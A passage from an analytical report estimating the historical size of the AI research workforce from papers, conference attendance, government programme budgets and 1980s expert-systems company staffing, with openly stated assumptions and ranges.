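The figure of four researcher-years per paper came from selective journals and conferences, where a paper usually takes more work. OpenAlex includes many papers that took much less. At 0.5 to 2 researcher-years per paper, its 258,000 papers imply between 129,000 and 516,000 researcher-years in 2024, which is compatible with the headcounts.

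Applying the same factors to the 3 million papers up to 2024 gives 1.5 to 6 million researcher-years. This is a very rough estimate for broad AI, because it combines two databases and assumes that the work per paper never changed.

The assumption that the labour per paper has stayed constant is doubtful because of co-authorship. Suppose the average paper had 1.5 authors in 1965 and 4.5 in 2024. Each paper now takes three times as much labour if researchers still sign as many papers a year as they did in 1965, but the same amount if they sign three times as many. Counting the names on papers would show a threefold rise per paper in both cases.

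The growth rate of the number of researchers equals the growth rate of papers minus the growth rate of papers per researcher-year. If papers per researcher-year halved between 1965 and 2024, they fell by 1.2 percent a year, so 9 percent annual growth in papers would mean about 10 percent annual growth in researchers. This would shift even more of the total effort into recent years. AI tools that make papers quicker to write could have the opposite effect, by letting the same number of people produce more papers.

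People who publish once inflate headcounts but add little to the total effort. If 70 percent of the 260,000 AI authors on Microsoft's list wrote one paper that took them three months, and the rest averaged six full-time years each, the one-time authors would account for 45,500 researcher-years, less than a tenth of the total, and the others for 468,000. For estimating effort, it is much more important to know how long the regular authors stayed in the field than how many people published once.

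Papers also undercount the work done in companies, which produced 11.5 percent of the 2024 papers in Stanford HAI's breakdown. If company researchers published a quarter as many papers per researcher-year as everyone else, correcting for this would raise the world total by about 35 percent. Because this correction scales up published papers, it misses teams that publish nothing, whose work can only be estimated from staff numbers.

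### Conferences before 2012

Conference attendance counts people directly, unlike the number of papers, but it also depends on where the conference is held. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) has the longest record. It first met in Washington in 1969 and then every second year until 2015. IJCAI's *All Proceedings* lists meetings in Stanford in 1973, Tbilisi in 1975, Tokyo in 1979 and Sydney in 1991. Many American researchers could easily get to Stanford, but few of them could get to Soviet Georgia. A change in attendance from one meeting to the next may therefore have little to do with the size of the field.

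Attendance at a single conference can be a very poor measure of the field's growth, even over decades. Nearly 1,000 people registered for IJCAI in 1977, and Stanford HAI puts its 2025 attendance at about 2,370. Most of the new researchers went to other conferences, so IJCAI grew by less than 2 percent a year while the number of AI papers grew more than a hundredfold.

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) began holding an annual conference in 1980. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the founders wanted a permanent organisation because IJCAI practically ceased to exist between meetings. They disliked large bureaucracies, so they hired a small staff and left the rest to volunteers, who reviewed the papers for the first conference in one weekend.

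Attendance at AAAI peaked in the mid-1980s. Buchanan credits the commercial boom in expert systems, which also filled the trade shows and brought advertising to the association's magazine. Many attendees had come to buy or sell software, so the peak in attendance was not necessarily a peak in research.

Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues (1986) received 817 papers for that year's conference, about twice as many as in 1984. They accepted 187 and rejected any that only applied existing technology. They also scheduled talks and panels for non-specialists throughout the week, so an engineer who wanted to install an expert system at an insurance company could learn a lot there without ever doing AI research.

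Submissions are a better sign of research activity than attendance, but they too can rise faster than the number of researchers. The number of AI papers was growing by 15 percent a year, which would have increased submissions by about a third in two years. The rest of the doubling may have come from newcomers, or from researchers who had previously submitted elsewhere.

### Conferences since 2012

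The deep-learning boom drew people to a different set of conferences. The largest is now NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference where the winners of the 2012 ImageNet competition presented their network that year. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019) reports that six of the seven largest AI conferences had 27,396 attendees in total in 2018 and that attendance had grown 21 percent a year since 2011, which implies about 7,300 in 2011. In 2025 NeurIPS alone had 26,380 attendees, according to Stanford HAI.

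The 21 percent is much higher than the growth in most paper series. One reason is that AI Impacts looked only at large conferences, and some of them were large because they had grown fastest. Smaller conferences had 4,754 attendees in 2018, about a sixth as many as the large ones. Another likely reason is that a growing share of researchers went to conferences, since companies were hiring and could pay for travel.

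The pandemic moved conferences online in 2020, and total attendance at nine of them almost doubled, according to the *2021 AI Index Report*. The number of AI researchers surely didn't grow that much, but people who could not have spent a week and a few thousand dollars on a trip could now watch from home. IROS, a robotics conference, had an unusually high count because it let people watch its sessions for up to three months.

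The organisers also counted online attendees in different ways. AAMAS, a conference on software agents, counted the people on its website, while KR, a conference on knowledge representation, counted registrations. ICAPS, a conference on automated planning, estimated 450 attendees because some people might have joined video calls anonymously. IJCAI postponed its 2020 meeting to January 2021, so it has no attendance figure for 2020.

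The distortion continued in 2021, when ICML, another machine-learning conference, had a large spike in attendance that Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) attributes to its online format. Counts since then often combine in-person and remote attendees. A forecaster estimating growth from attendance would do best to use data only through 2019, or to collect in-person figures separately.

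The list of conferences counted also changes. Our World in Data's 2025 edition covered 13, while Stanford HAI's 2026 report names 16. The latest total is about 101,000 attendees in 2025. That includes 7,730 at ICCV, which was not due to meet again until 2027, so the 2026 total could fall even if every other conference grows a little.

### What attendance measures

The *2021 AI Index Report* describes conference attendance as an indication of "broader industrial and academic interest". Besides researchers, big AI conferences attract exhibitors, recruiters, investors and students looking for jobs. More of these other attendees come when AI is profitable, so attendance tends to exaggerate booms and the slumps that follow them.

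Room size can hide growth in the field. NeurIPS sold out within minutes in 2018, so the number of tickets limited its attendance. When a conference like this moves to a bigger convention centre, the rise in attendance can look like a burst of growth in the field.

Attendance totals also count some researchers several times and miss others. A computer-vision researcher might go to CVPR in June, ICCV in October and NeurIPS in December, and be counted three times. Another might work full-time on AI in a company laboratory that never sends her to conferences.

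Converting attendance to a headcount requires a guess about each of these problems. If the average attendee in 2025 went to 1.5 of the conferences and 80 percent of attendees were researchers, the 101,000 attendances represent about 54,000 researchers. That implies a total of about 108,000 active AI researchers if half of them went to at least one conference, and about 270,000 if only a fifth did. These totals are consistent with the range from papers, but the agreement is weak evidence because all three inputs are guesses.

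Society membership is an even less reliable measure over long periods. The ACM's AI interest group lost roughly two thirds of its members between 1978 and 2014, while Microsoft's growth rates imply that the number of AI papers rose more than thirtyfold between 1978 and 2010. The group probably lost members to AAAI and to specialised societies such as the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society. Membership can still be useful over short periods when researchers have few societies to choose from, as with the ACM group's growth in the 1970s.

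## Government budgets from 1960 to 2000

Indexes of research papers have sparse coverage of AI's first few decades. Government accounts are a useful check on them, because governments paid for much of the research. In the United States, ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. The council also found that federal money made up the vast majority of university research funds across computing as a whole.

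Converting a budget into researcher-years requires estimating the share spent on AI and the annual cost of supporting one researcher. The AI share is usually harder to estimate, because agencies often funded AI, chips, networks and vehicles under the same budget heading.

### The cost of a researcher-year

If S is the money spent, a is the share that went to AI, and c is the full cost of one researcher for one year, then

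researcher-years = S × a / c

The cost of a researcher-year has to be in the prices of the time, and it is much higher than a salary. For example, if a scientist earned $40,000 a year in the mid-1980s, benefits of 25 percent would bring the cost to $50,000. Overhead, the charge an institution adds for its buildings and administration, might add 50 percent to that, bringing it to $75,000. Another $15,000 for computers and travel would make the total $90,000.

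Those inputs are only illustrative, but DARPA's planners arrived at a similar cost. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's large computing programme of the 1980s, describes a 1983 plan to create 15 to 20 research communities of about 100 professionals each. At full size, the programme was to cost 150 million dollars a year, or 75,000 to 100,000 dollars per professional. This is a planning figure, and some of the professionals would have been engineers who did no research, but it is a reasonable starting point for other years.

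Consumer prices in the United States roughly tripled between 1965 and 1983, then rose by about half between 1983 and 1995. Adjusting the 1983 range for these changes gives the following costs:

| Year | Cost of a researcher-year (dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 24,000–32,000 |
| 1973 | 33,000–45,000 |
| 1983 | 75,000–100,000 |
| 1988 | 90,000–120,000 |
| 1995 | 115,000–155,000 |

The 1965 range is probably too low. Computers were very expensive then, so equipment took a larger share of a laboratory's budget than it did later.

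The cost of a researcher-year also depends on who did the work. A doctoral student might cost a third as much as a staff scientist, and both count as researchers under the Frascati rules. A million dollars therefore bought more researcher-years at a university than at a defence contractor.

Economists sometimes use a simpler method. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), divide research and development spending by the average pay of highly educated workers to get what they call the effective number of researchers. With average pay of 40,000 dollars, a budget of 90 million dollars would give 2,250 effective researchers. Dividing the same budget by the full cost of 90,000 dollars per person in the example above gives 1,000 people.

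The two methods differ because Bloom and his colleagues include overhead and equipment in spending but not in the cost per researcher. Their purpose is to measure growth, and both methods give the same growth rate if overhead and equipment always take the same share of spending. Their method also gives twice the weight to a scientist paid twice as much, which crudely adjusts for quality. However, the full cost per researcher is better for estimating total researcher-years since 1956.

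### ARPA and its laboratories

AI research received federal money before ARPA began funding it. The Air Force, through its think tank RAND, paid for most of the work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project in 1957 on a verbal agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and they agreed to supervise some of the six mathematics students his laboratory was supporting. A search for AI in federal budgets would miss this project.

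In 1962 ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which changed the scale of the research. IPTO funded Project MAC at MIT, a programme on sharing one computer among many users that cost 2.3 million dollars a year. About a third of the money went to AI, enough for 24 to 32 researcher-years a year at the 1965 costs above.

IPTO's other main university laboratories were at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, where McCarthy moved in 1963. A larger allocation in 1965 let Stanford upgrade its computers and start five team projects. If each of these two universities received about as much for AI as MIT, the three laboratories together had the equivalent of 70 to 100 full-time researchers. The Stanford Research Institute, a separate organisation, joined them in 1966 and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

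It is hard to be more exact because ARPA didn't ask the laboratories to report how they used the money. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled that his group described its plans in general terms, then did what it thought was right. J. C. R. Licklider, IPTO's first director, also had a broad idea of AI that included computer graphics and hand-eye coordination. ARPA created a formal AI programme with its own budget line only after Lawrence Roberts took over the office in 1969.

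The funding for the speech programme that Roberts started in 1971 is much easier to convert into researcher-years. He committed 3 million dollars a year for five years to build a system that could understand continuous speech. The original target was a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to reduce it to 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. At 1973 costs, the 15 million dollars paid for about 330 to 450 researcher-years, spread over five main groups and some smaller ones.

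The money produced several rival systems, of which Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target. HARPY may have exceeded it, but DARPA and the researchers had never fully agreed how to test the systems. DARPA ended the programme without funding the five-year follow-up that Roberts had planned.

### The cuts of the 1970s

Political support for military research weakened during the Vietnam War. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from supporting basic research without a direct and apparent military use. According to Roland and Shiman, Congress repealed it the following year, but the department kept policies it had adopted in response. In constant dollars, DARPA's total budget fell steadily from 1970 to 1976, and by 1979 it had not regained its 1970 level.

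The change affected AI most under George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He wanted milestones and practical products, cut speech research sharply, and kept IPTO's total budget flat. Prices rose by about 13 percent between 1975 and 1977, so the flat budget lost more than a tenth of its purchasing power. The share of IPTO's money going to basic research fell from around 60 percent at the start of the 1970s to 42 percent in the 1980 budget.

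The National Research Council concludes that the flow of DARPA's AI money to the three main university laboratories did not stop "or even diminish much", though the agency demanded more reports and results. The Stanford Research Institute, which had committed itself heavily to robotics, suffered when DARPA moved money out of that area.

These budgets are a poor guide to how many people worked on AI, because the ACM interest group grew fast while the field's biggest sponsor had less to spend. Many of the newcomers must have had other employers or sources of money.

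### Britain and the Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Lighthill to review AI in the early 1970s, although he had no background in the subject. His 1973 report divided the field into practical automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill saw value in the first two but thought the work on robots had failed. He also argued that AI's successes came from older disciplines.

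The report did the most damage at the University of Edinburgh, which had Britain's largest AI group. Smaller groups survived there and at a few other universities. The report also led the US Defense Department to set up a panel to review DARPA's AI programme, and the panel raised some of the same doubts.

Britain's cuts had little direct effect on the total number of researcher-years. If the country had 100 AI researchers in 1973 and the cuts removed half of them for ten years, the loss was 500 researcher-years, or about 0.03 percent of 1.5 million, the lowest total implied by papers up to 2024.

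### Strategic Computing: the promise and the money

DARPA's next big programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, had a much larger planned budget of about 1 billion dollars. The agency's plan, published in October 1983, presented it as a ten-year effort to achieve machine intelligence. Japan had announced its own plan for intelligent computers two years earlier, and fear of falling behind helped DARPA win over Congress.

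The final accounts, which Roland and Shiman obtained through a freedom of information request, total 1,000.4 million dollars for 1983 to 1993, almost exactly the amount promised. It is unclear from the documents whether this money was committed or paid out. Secret programmes also took money from the budget and added money to it, in roughly equal amounts according to a former DARPA manager.

The yearly figures are much less tidy:

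| Fiscal year | Planned | Spent or allocated | Counted as AI in federal totals | Programme's own AI budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | – | 49 | – |
| 1985 | 95 | 68 | 63 | – |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 | 116 | 19.8 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 | 92 | 22.9 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 | 115 | – |

Amounts are in millions of dollars. The first two columns and the last come from Roland and Shiman. The federal totals come from the National Research Council, which took them from a 1992 study by Goldstein and printed them with and without Strategic Computing. The column here is the difference between the two versions.

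Spending fell short of the plan partly because of general budget cuts and partly because DARPA transferred its work on fast gallium arsenide chips to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. In 1986, Congress also set aside $12 million of the $116 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

Goldstein's totals count nearly all of Strategic Computing as AI research, and the 1986 total is identical to the programme's whole budget. But the programme itself budgeted 19.8 million dollars for AI that year, or 17 percent of its total, and 22 percent in 1987. Most of the rest went to chips, parallel computers, shared equipment and military applications.

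Some of the applications clearly included AI. Martin Marietta was building a self-driving vehicle for open country, and other contractors were writing expert systems to help naval staff track their ships. This work counts as broad AI, though much of the vehicle's cost was ordinary engineering. The parallel computers should not be counted, because they contributed computing power. A sensible estimate of AI's share of the whole programme is therefore above 20 percent but well below 100 percent.

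AI's share of the billion dollars DARPA spent on Strategic Computing also changed over time. DARPA spent more than half of the money after 1988, when it was turning from machine intelligence to high-performance computing. Jacob Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, thought AI lacked the ideas to justify a crash programme. The office's combined budget for AI and robotics fell from 47 million dollars in 1987 to less than 31 million in 1989. DARPA continued to fund work through the Strategic Computing account, but the account's name no longer described that work well.

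### Strategic Computing in researcher-years

The programme's total converts to very different numbers of researcher-years, depending on the assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share counted as AI | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| AI spending (millions of dollars) | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a researcher-year (dollars) | 200,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Researcher-years | 1,000 | 3,300 | 11,000 |

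The low case assumes a high cost because about 60 percent of the money was to go to industry, mostly to defence contractors that also had to build hardware. The high case uses the low end of DARPA's planning figure in 1988 prices. Cost accounts for a factor of about two between the low and high cases, and the AI share for a factor of five.

The number of projects gives a rough check on the cost per person. By the autumn of 1987, 153 projects were under way at 91 institutions. That year's 102 million dollars would have paid for about 510 people at 200,000 dollars each, or about 1,140 at 90,000 dollars each. That is three to seven people per project. Both three and seven are believable for a research contract, so the check can't narrow the range of costs.

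Bloom and his colleagues' method would convert the full billion dollars into 25,000 effective researcher-years if skilled workers earned an average of 40,000 dollars a year. Counting all of those years as AI research would mean using both the widest definition of AI and a method that doesn't account for overhead.

The federal totals without Strategic Computing are more useful for measuring the field. They rose from 57 million dollars in 1984 to 159 million in 1988. Adding 20 to 40 percent of Strategic Computing's 1988 money brings that year's AI total to between 182 and 205 million dollars. If a researcher-year cost 90,000 to 200,000 dollars, this paid for about 900 to 2,300 researcher-years.

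Extrapolating the growth rates in the paper series back from 2024 gives about 8,600 AI papers worldwide in 1988. At 0.5 to 2 researcher-years per paper, that is 4,300 to 17,200 researcher-years. The middle values of both ranges imply that the US government paid for about a sixth of the world's AI research that year. This seems plausible, but the ranges are so wide that the true share could be much smaller or larger.

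### Japan, Britain and Europe in the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project in October 1981, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers designed for logical reasoning. A new institute in Tokyo opened in 1982 with about 40 researchers, on loan from computer companies and government laboratories. By the time the project ended in 1992, the government had spent a little over 50 billion yen, or about 400 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time.

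If a researcher-year cost 20 million yen, that money paid for 2,500 researcher-years. Even with an average staff of 100 over ten years, the institute itself would have accounted for only 1,000 of them. Much of the remaining money went to companies that built the machines, and whether their engineers were doing AI research is debatable.

Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 and gave British AI researchers a large sponsor again after ten years of little funding. Its announced budget was 350 million pounds over five years, of which the government was to pay 200 million and companies 150 million. The programme's four main areas were software engineering, chips, the ways people and computers interact, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", its name for much of AI.

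In 1984 the European Community started ESPRIT, an information technology research programme. Its first five-year phase had a budget of 1.5 billion ECU, the accounting currency that preceded the euro. The Community paid half and the participants paid the rest. ESPRIT covered chips, software, office systems and factory automation as well as advanced information processing, which included most of the AI work.

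Companies spent part of their half of these budgets on the salaries of people they already employed. These employees' time still counts as research effort if they were working on AI, but a company that moved existing projects into Alvey or ESPRIT did not add any researchers.

A rough conversion puts the programmes on the same scale. The AI shares and the foreign costs are guesses:

| Programme | Total money | Share counted as AI | Cost of a researcher-year | Researcher-years |
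|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech programme, 1971–76 | 15 million dollars | 100% | 33,000–45,000 dollars | 330–450 |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | 50 billion yen | 50–100% | 20 million yen | 1,250–2,500 |
| Alvey, 1983–88 | 350 million pounds | 10–25% | 40,000 pounds | 900–2,200 |
| ESPRIT, first phase, 1984–88 | 1.5 billion ECU | 5–15% | 70,000 ECU | 1,100–3,200 |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | 1 billion dollars | 20–100% | 90,000–200,000 dollars | 1,000–11,000 |

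The five programmes took between 4,600 and 19,000 researcher-years in total. They were among the most famous public efforts in the field's history, but even the high figure is a little over 1 percent of the lowest total implied by papers up to 2024.

These budgets also look small compared with the amount of AI research done at the time. At the same rate of 0.5 to 2 researcher-years per paper, the papers published before 1995 would represent about 90,000 to 360,000 researcher-years. The gap is probably partly because other sponsors funded much of the research in those decades, and partly because an early paper took less work than a recent one.

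### The National Science Foundation and the 1990s

Goldstein's series of federal AI spending ends in 1988, so estimates for the 1990s have to draw on the budgets of programmes that mixed AI with other work. DARPA's programme in intelligent systems and software received roughly 60 million dollars in 1995, but it also covered software tools and manufacturing. DARPA's budget for basic research in information sciences, which included some AI, fell from 35 million dollars in 1991 to 22 million in 1996.

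The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian sponsor of basic research in the United States, became more important as military support for basic AI research weakened. Civilian agencies supplied 27 percent of federal money for basic AI research in 1984 and 41 percent in 1988, when they spent $35 million. The $35 million includes spending by NASA and the National Institutes of Health, so it is an upper limit on NSF spending.

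The best-known estimate of the NSF's AI spending, by Sinick and Muehlhauser, is for 2011. The foundation spent 636 million dollars on computer science that year, of which 169 million went to the Information and Intelligent Systems division. The division had three programmes, and Sinick and Muehlhauser assumed that each received a third, which gave 56 million dollars for the one called Robust Intelligence. The even split is a guess, and the other two programmes, on managing information and on how people use computers, probably also supported some work that counts as broad AI.

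The division's budget rose by 530 percent between 1996 and 2011, which implies a budget of about 27 million dollars in 1996. Apart from a 60 percent jump in 2003, it grew by an average of about 10 percent a year, so it was probably about 40 million dollars in 2000. A third of that is 13 million dollars, which would fund 75 to 100 researcher-years at the 1983 planning cost adjusted to 2000 prices.

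That figure is almost certainly too low for the work the grants supported. NSF grants usually pay a professor for no more than two months of the year, because the university already pays a salary for teaching and research. Most of the professor's research time is therefore missing from the foundation's budget. The grants also pay many students, who cost less than the average researcher.

### What budgets leave out

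The Dartmouth workshop is a small example of how much work a budget can miss when others fund part of it. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, which would buy about a third of a researcher-year at the 1983 planning cost per researcher-year, adjusted to 1956 prices. Attendance records suggest that the workshop took between 0.5 and 1.25 researcher-years. The grant mainly covered the academics' summer salaries and expenses, and companies such as IBM paid their own people.

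Government budgets leave out research funded by companies, which made up a growing share of the total in later decades. The federal government paid for about two thirds of American computer research in the 1950s. Roland and Shiman put its share at half in 1965, a quarter in 1975, and 15 percent by 1979. If AI had followed the same course, total spending on it would have been twice the federal figure in 1965 and almost seven times the federal figure in 1979.

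Those multipliers are too high for AI, which depended more on government funding than the rest of computing did. But IBM and Bell Laboratories employed speech researchers for decades, and IBM continued its speech research after DARPA closed its own programme. A series based only on federal money therefore probably understates the growth in AI research.

Companies also put their own money into government projects. In 1986 DARPA awarded 13.2 million dollars to a team led by Lockheed and 8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft to develop a computer assistant for fighter pilots. Each company paid half the cost of its work, hoping to win a contract for the next fighter, and DARPA's accounts cover only the other half.

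Some public money for AI is easy to overlook because it came from agencies with other missions. NASA helped start DENDRAL, an early expert system for working out the structure of chemical compounds, because it expected to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets. The CIA contributed to a system that searched reconnaissance photographs for submarines and bombers.

The largest gap is probably the Soviet Union, whose researchers do not appear in histories based on American budgets. They worked at institutes of the Academy of Sciences and in the defence industry, and one of their programs, Kaissa, won the first world computer chess championship in 1974. An institute's budget typically covered all its work, from control theory to computer design, so it does not show spending on AI alone. Converting roubles to dollars at the official exchange rate would also be misleading, since Soviet pay and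 prices had little to do with that rate. Counting the staff of the relevant groups would make more sense.

### Whether budgets lead or lag

Budgets tend to rise before the number of researchers does. An agency can double its spending in a year or two, but a doctorate takes about five. Federal AI funding outside Strategic Computing grew 2.8-fold between 1984 and 1988. If skilled pay rose by 5 percent a year, the 1988 budget could employ 2.3 times as many people as the 1984 budget. The number of AI papers rose only 1.75-fold over the same period, or about 15 percent a year.

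Publishing delays may explain part of the difference, since a project that started in 1986 might not produce its first papers until 1988. Contractors could also move engineers from other work, or describe existing projects as AI. The National Research Council warns that budget categories for programmes like Strategic Computing are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. A surge in funding can also raise researchers' pay, in which case some of the money buys no extra research.

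Cuts also appear in budgets first. DARPA's computing office cut its AI and robotics funding by a third in the two years after 1987, but the number of AI papers kept growing. Researchers who lost a grant could look for another sponsor, teach more, or do similar work under another name.

Budgets therefore exaggerate both booms and slumps in the number of researchers. A forecaster can reduce the problem by averaging spending over five or ten years before converting it to a headcount, though this also blurs the timing of real changes.

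## The expert-systems workforce of the 1980s

Government budgets exclude most of the people companies hired during the expert-systems boom. Some worked for new firms that sold AI software or the computers to run it. Many more worked for manufacturers, banks and insurers that built expert systems for their own use. They published few papers, partly because conferences such as AAAI turned away papers that only applied existing technology. Any estimate of their number has to come from payrolls and sales figures, which survive for only a handful of companies.

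### Counting staff

Symbolics, the largest AI company of the decade, built Lisp machines. These were workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. Twenty-one people founded the company in 1980, 12 of them AI researchers from MIT, and by May 1986 it employed 880 people, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

Later accounts give lower figures for Symbolics. The Los Angeles Times (1993) put the peak at 700 employees in 1986, and an insider's account in History of CG's *Symbolics Graphics Division* gives more than 650 for 1985. The payroll figure from the time is more believable because Symbolics laid off 160 people, apparently in early 1987, and Tech Monitor reported this as 17 percent of the workforce. That implies about 940 employees before the cut.

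The software companies were much smaller. The four best known were IntelliCorp, Teknowledge, Inference and Carnegie Group, which the industry called the "Gang of Four". They sold tools for building expert systems, so customers only had to supply the rules. Teknowledge had 200 employees when it announced, apparently in early 1988, that it would cut 60 of them, according to Tech Monitor. *Addendum on Market Perception of Inference Corp* (1989), by the market research firm INPUT, puts Inference's staff at 85 in April 1989.

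IntelliCorp had about 180 employees in the year to June 1986, if its revenue per employee was the same as Teknowledge's. IntelliCorp's revenue that year was $18.6 million. Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge expected sales of about $20.5 million in what was evidently the year to June 1987, or $102,500 for each of its 200 employees.

| Company | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics, early 1987 | 940 | Implied by the size of a layoff |
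| Teknowledge, early 1988 | 200 | Press report |
| IntelliCorp, mid-1986 | 180 | Revenue at Teknowledge's rate |
| Inference, April 1989 | 85 | INPUT |
| Carnegie Group | 85–200 | Assumed to be between Inference and Teknowledge |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | 100–300 | Assumed to be well below Symbolics |

These six companies together had about 1,600 to 1,900 employees, at least half of them at Symbolics. The counts are from dates up to three years apart, so the total is only a rough estimate for any one year.

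### Counting revenue

The other method divides the whole industry's revenue by revenue per employee. DM Data, an Arizona consulting firm, put sales of expert-systems software at $74 million in 1985 and about $140 million in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts ‘Experts’ in the Office*. At $102,500 per employee, the 1986 figure implies about 1,400 people.

That is more than twice the 550 to 670 people in the table who worked for the Gang of Four. The two methods are compatible, because IntelliCorp and Teknowledge together had less than a quarter of the $140 million. The other people presumably worked for smaller vendors and the AI divisions of big computer companies. But both methods rely on Teknowledge's revenue per employee, so their agreement is weaker than it looks.

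A second series of revenue figures is lower. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter issue edited by Paul Harmon, put American tool vendors' income at $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, including consulting. These figures imply about 860 and 1,020 employees. The two firms may have counted different things, so the lower figures don't prove that the market had shrunk since 1986. Harmon noted that the London consultancy Ovum's figures were about twice his, probably because Ovum had overlooked discounts and site licences.

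Harmon's numbers are also rough. He described his method as "less than scientific", and the text and the table give different figures for sales of mid-sized tools. Revenue per employee is uncertain too. In the quarter before its layoffs, Teknowledge's sales were running at only $76,000 a year per employee, and using that figure would raise the estimated 1989 headcount to almost 1,400.

The expert-systems workforce at all American vendors peaked at an estimated 2,700 people around the start of 1987. That includes 1,400 for software, 940 for Symbolics, and a guess of about 400 for Lisp Machines Inc. and the Lisp-machine staff at Texas Instruments and Xerox.

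### What the famous totals include

Histories of AI often repeat much larger numbers, such as the claim that companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI by 1985, mostly on their own AI departments. This figure usually appears without a breakdown, but vendors' sales can account for only a small part of it. Expert-systems software brought in $74 million that year, and Symbolics had sales of about $69 million. Even if all other AI products brought in as much as these two combined, some $700 million would have to be in-house spending.

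Makers of Lisp machines had sold perhaps 7,000 in total by 1988. At $70,000 each, that would come to about half a billion dollars over the whole decade. Another common claim, that an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in 1987 when the market for Lisp machines collapsed, therefore can't refer to a year's sales of the machines. Symbolics was the biggest company in AI, and its product revenue was $101.6 million in fiscal 1986, according to *Symbolics*, a company history from an MIT course.

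Market reports also differed in which products they counted as AI. INPUT (1985) included expert systems and software that processes typed English, and INPUT (1986) also included programming languages and hardware. Totals from different reports can't be compared without checking what each one included.

Some of the large numbers in circulation were forecasts. DM Data expected software sales of $570 million in 1989, more than five times what Harmon later estimated for that year. Converting the forecast into staff gives about 5,600 people, more than twice as many as the vendors hired.

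### In-house groups and XCON

The best-documented in-house group was at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker. Customers ordered VAX computers as a list of parts, and some lists included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. DEC's expert system, XCON, checked each order, added what was missing and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. It went into use in 1981, and for several years it was the only commercial expert system by which other companies could judge the technology, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*.

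*R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 article by Stephen Polit, who worked in one of DEC's AI groups, describes how the company staffed XCON. John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon designed the system and delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules. DEC then formed a group to maintain it. Most members were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. By the time the article appeared, XCON had 2,500 rules.

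DEC's specialist groups were small. One had four AI professionals, who built expert systems for other departments, and Polit's own group had six. A training programme gave other employees 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. It was meant to supply people who could support the company's systems and, Polit wrote, not to produce AI researchers. The online *A History of AI* reports that 59 technical staff maintained XCON later in the decade, but cites no source.

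There is no such detail for most other companies, so the in-house total has to be estimated more roughly. If companies spent $700 million of the supposed billion on in-house work and each person cost $100,000 a year, they employed about 7,000 people.

A ratio from the 1990s gives a lower figure. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put neural networks and fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with imprecise categories, at $150 million in 1993. About $32 million of that was vendors' revenue, and most of the rest was development inside companies and government. If the ratio of in-house spending to software sales was the same for expert systems, which had $140 million of software sales in 1986, in-house spending was about $520 million, or 5,200 people.

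A third approach is to estimate the workforce from the number of systems. Harmon thought there were several hundred medium or large systems in use and several thousand smaller ones. If 300 larger systems took ten people each and 3,000 smaller ones took half a person each, the total was 4,500 people.

All three results depend on guesses, but they are close enough to suggest about 6,000 in-house staff in the United States at the peak. Adding the vendors' staff brings the total in commercial AI to 8,700 people.

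The world total was higher than the American one. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) profiles at least six Japanese companies, including Canon, Fujitsu and Sanwa Bank. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an extract from an Ovum report, says that big European electronics companies such as Siemens, Bull and Olivetti ran their own programmes. If the rest of the world had half as many people as the United States, the world peak was about 13,000.

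### How much of it was research

If the American workforce grew steadily from nothing at the start of 1980 to 8,700 at the start of 1987, then fell steadily to half that by the end of 1993, it did about 76,000 person-years of work over the 14 years. Most of these people did something other than research, so not all of those person-years can count as researcher-years.

Symbolics had 250 of its 880 employees in Chatsworth, California, where it made its machines, and it had 35 sales offices. Software vendors earned roughly a quarter of their income from consulting, which mostly meant building systems for customers. It therefore seems fair to assume that half of all vendor staff worked in manufacturing, sales, support and administration, a quarter built systems for customers, and a quarter developed the tools and machines. The table is also based on the assumption that one in ten in-house staff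 worked in a laboratory or advanced development group.

The rest were knowledge engineers, who interviewed specialists and turned what they knew into rules, or people who maintained the finished systems.

| Group | People at the peak | Person-years, 1980–1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and machine developers at vendors | 675 | 5,900 |
| In-house laboratory staff | 600 | 5,300 |
| Knowledge engineers and maintainers | 6,075 | 53,200 |
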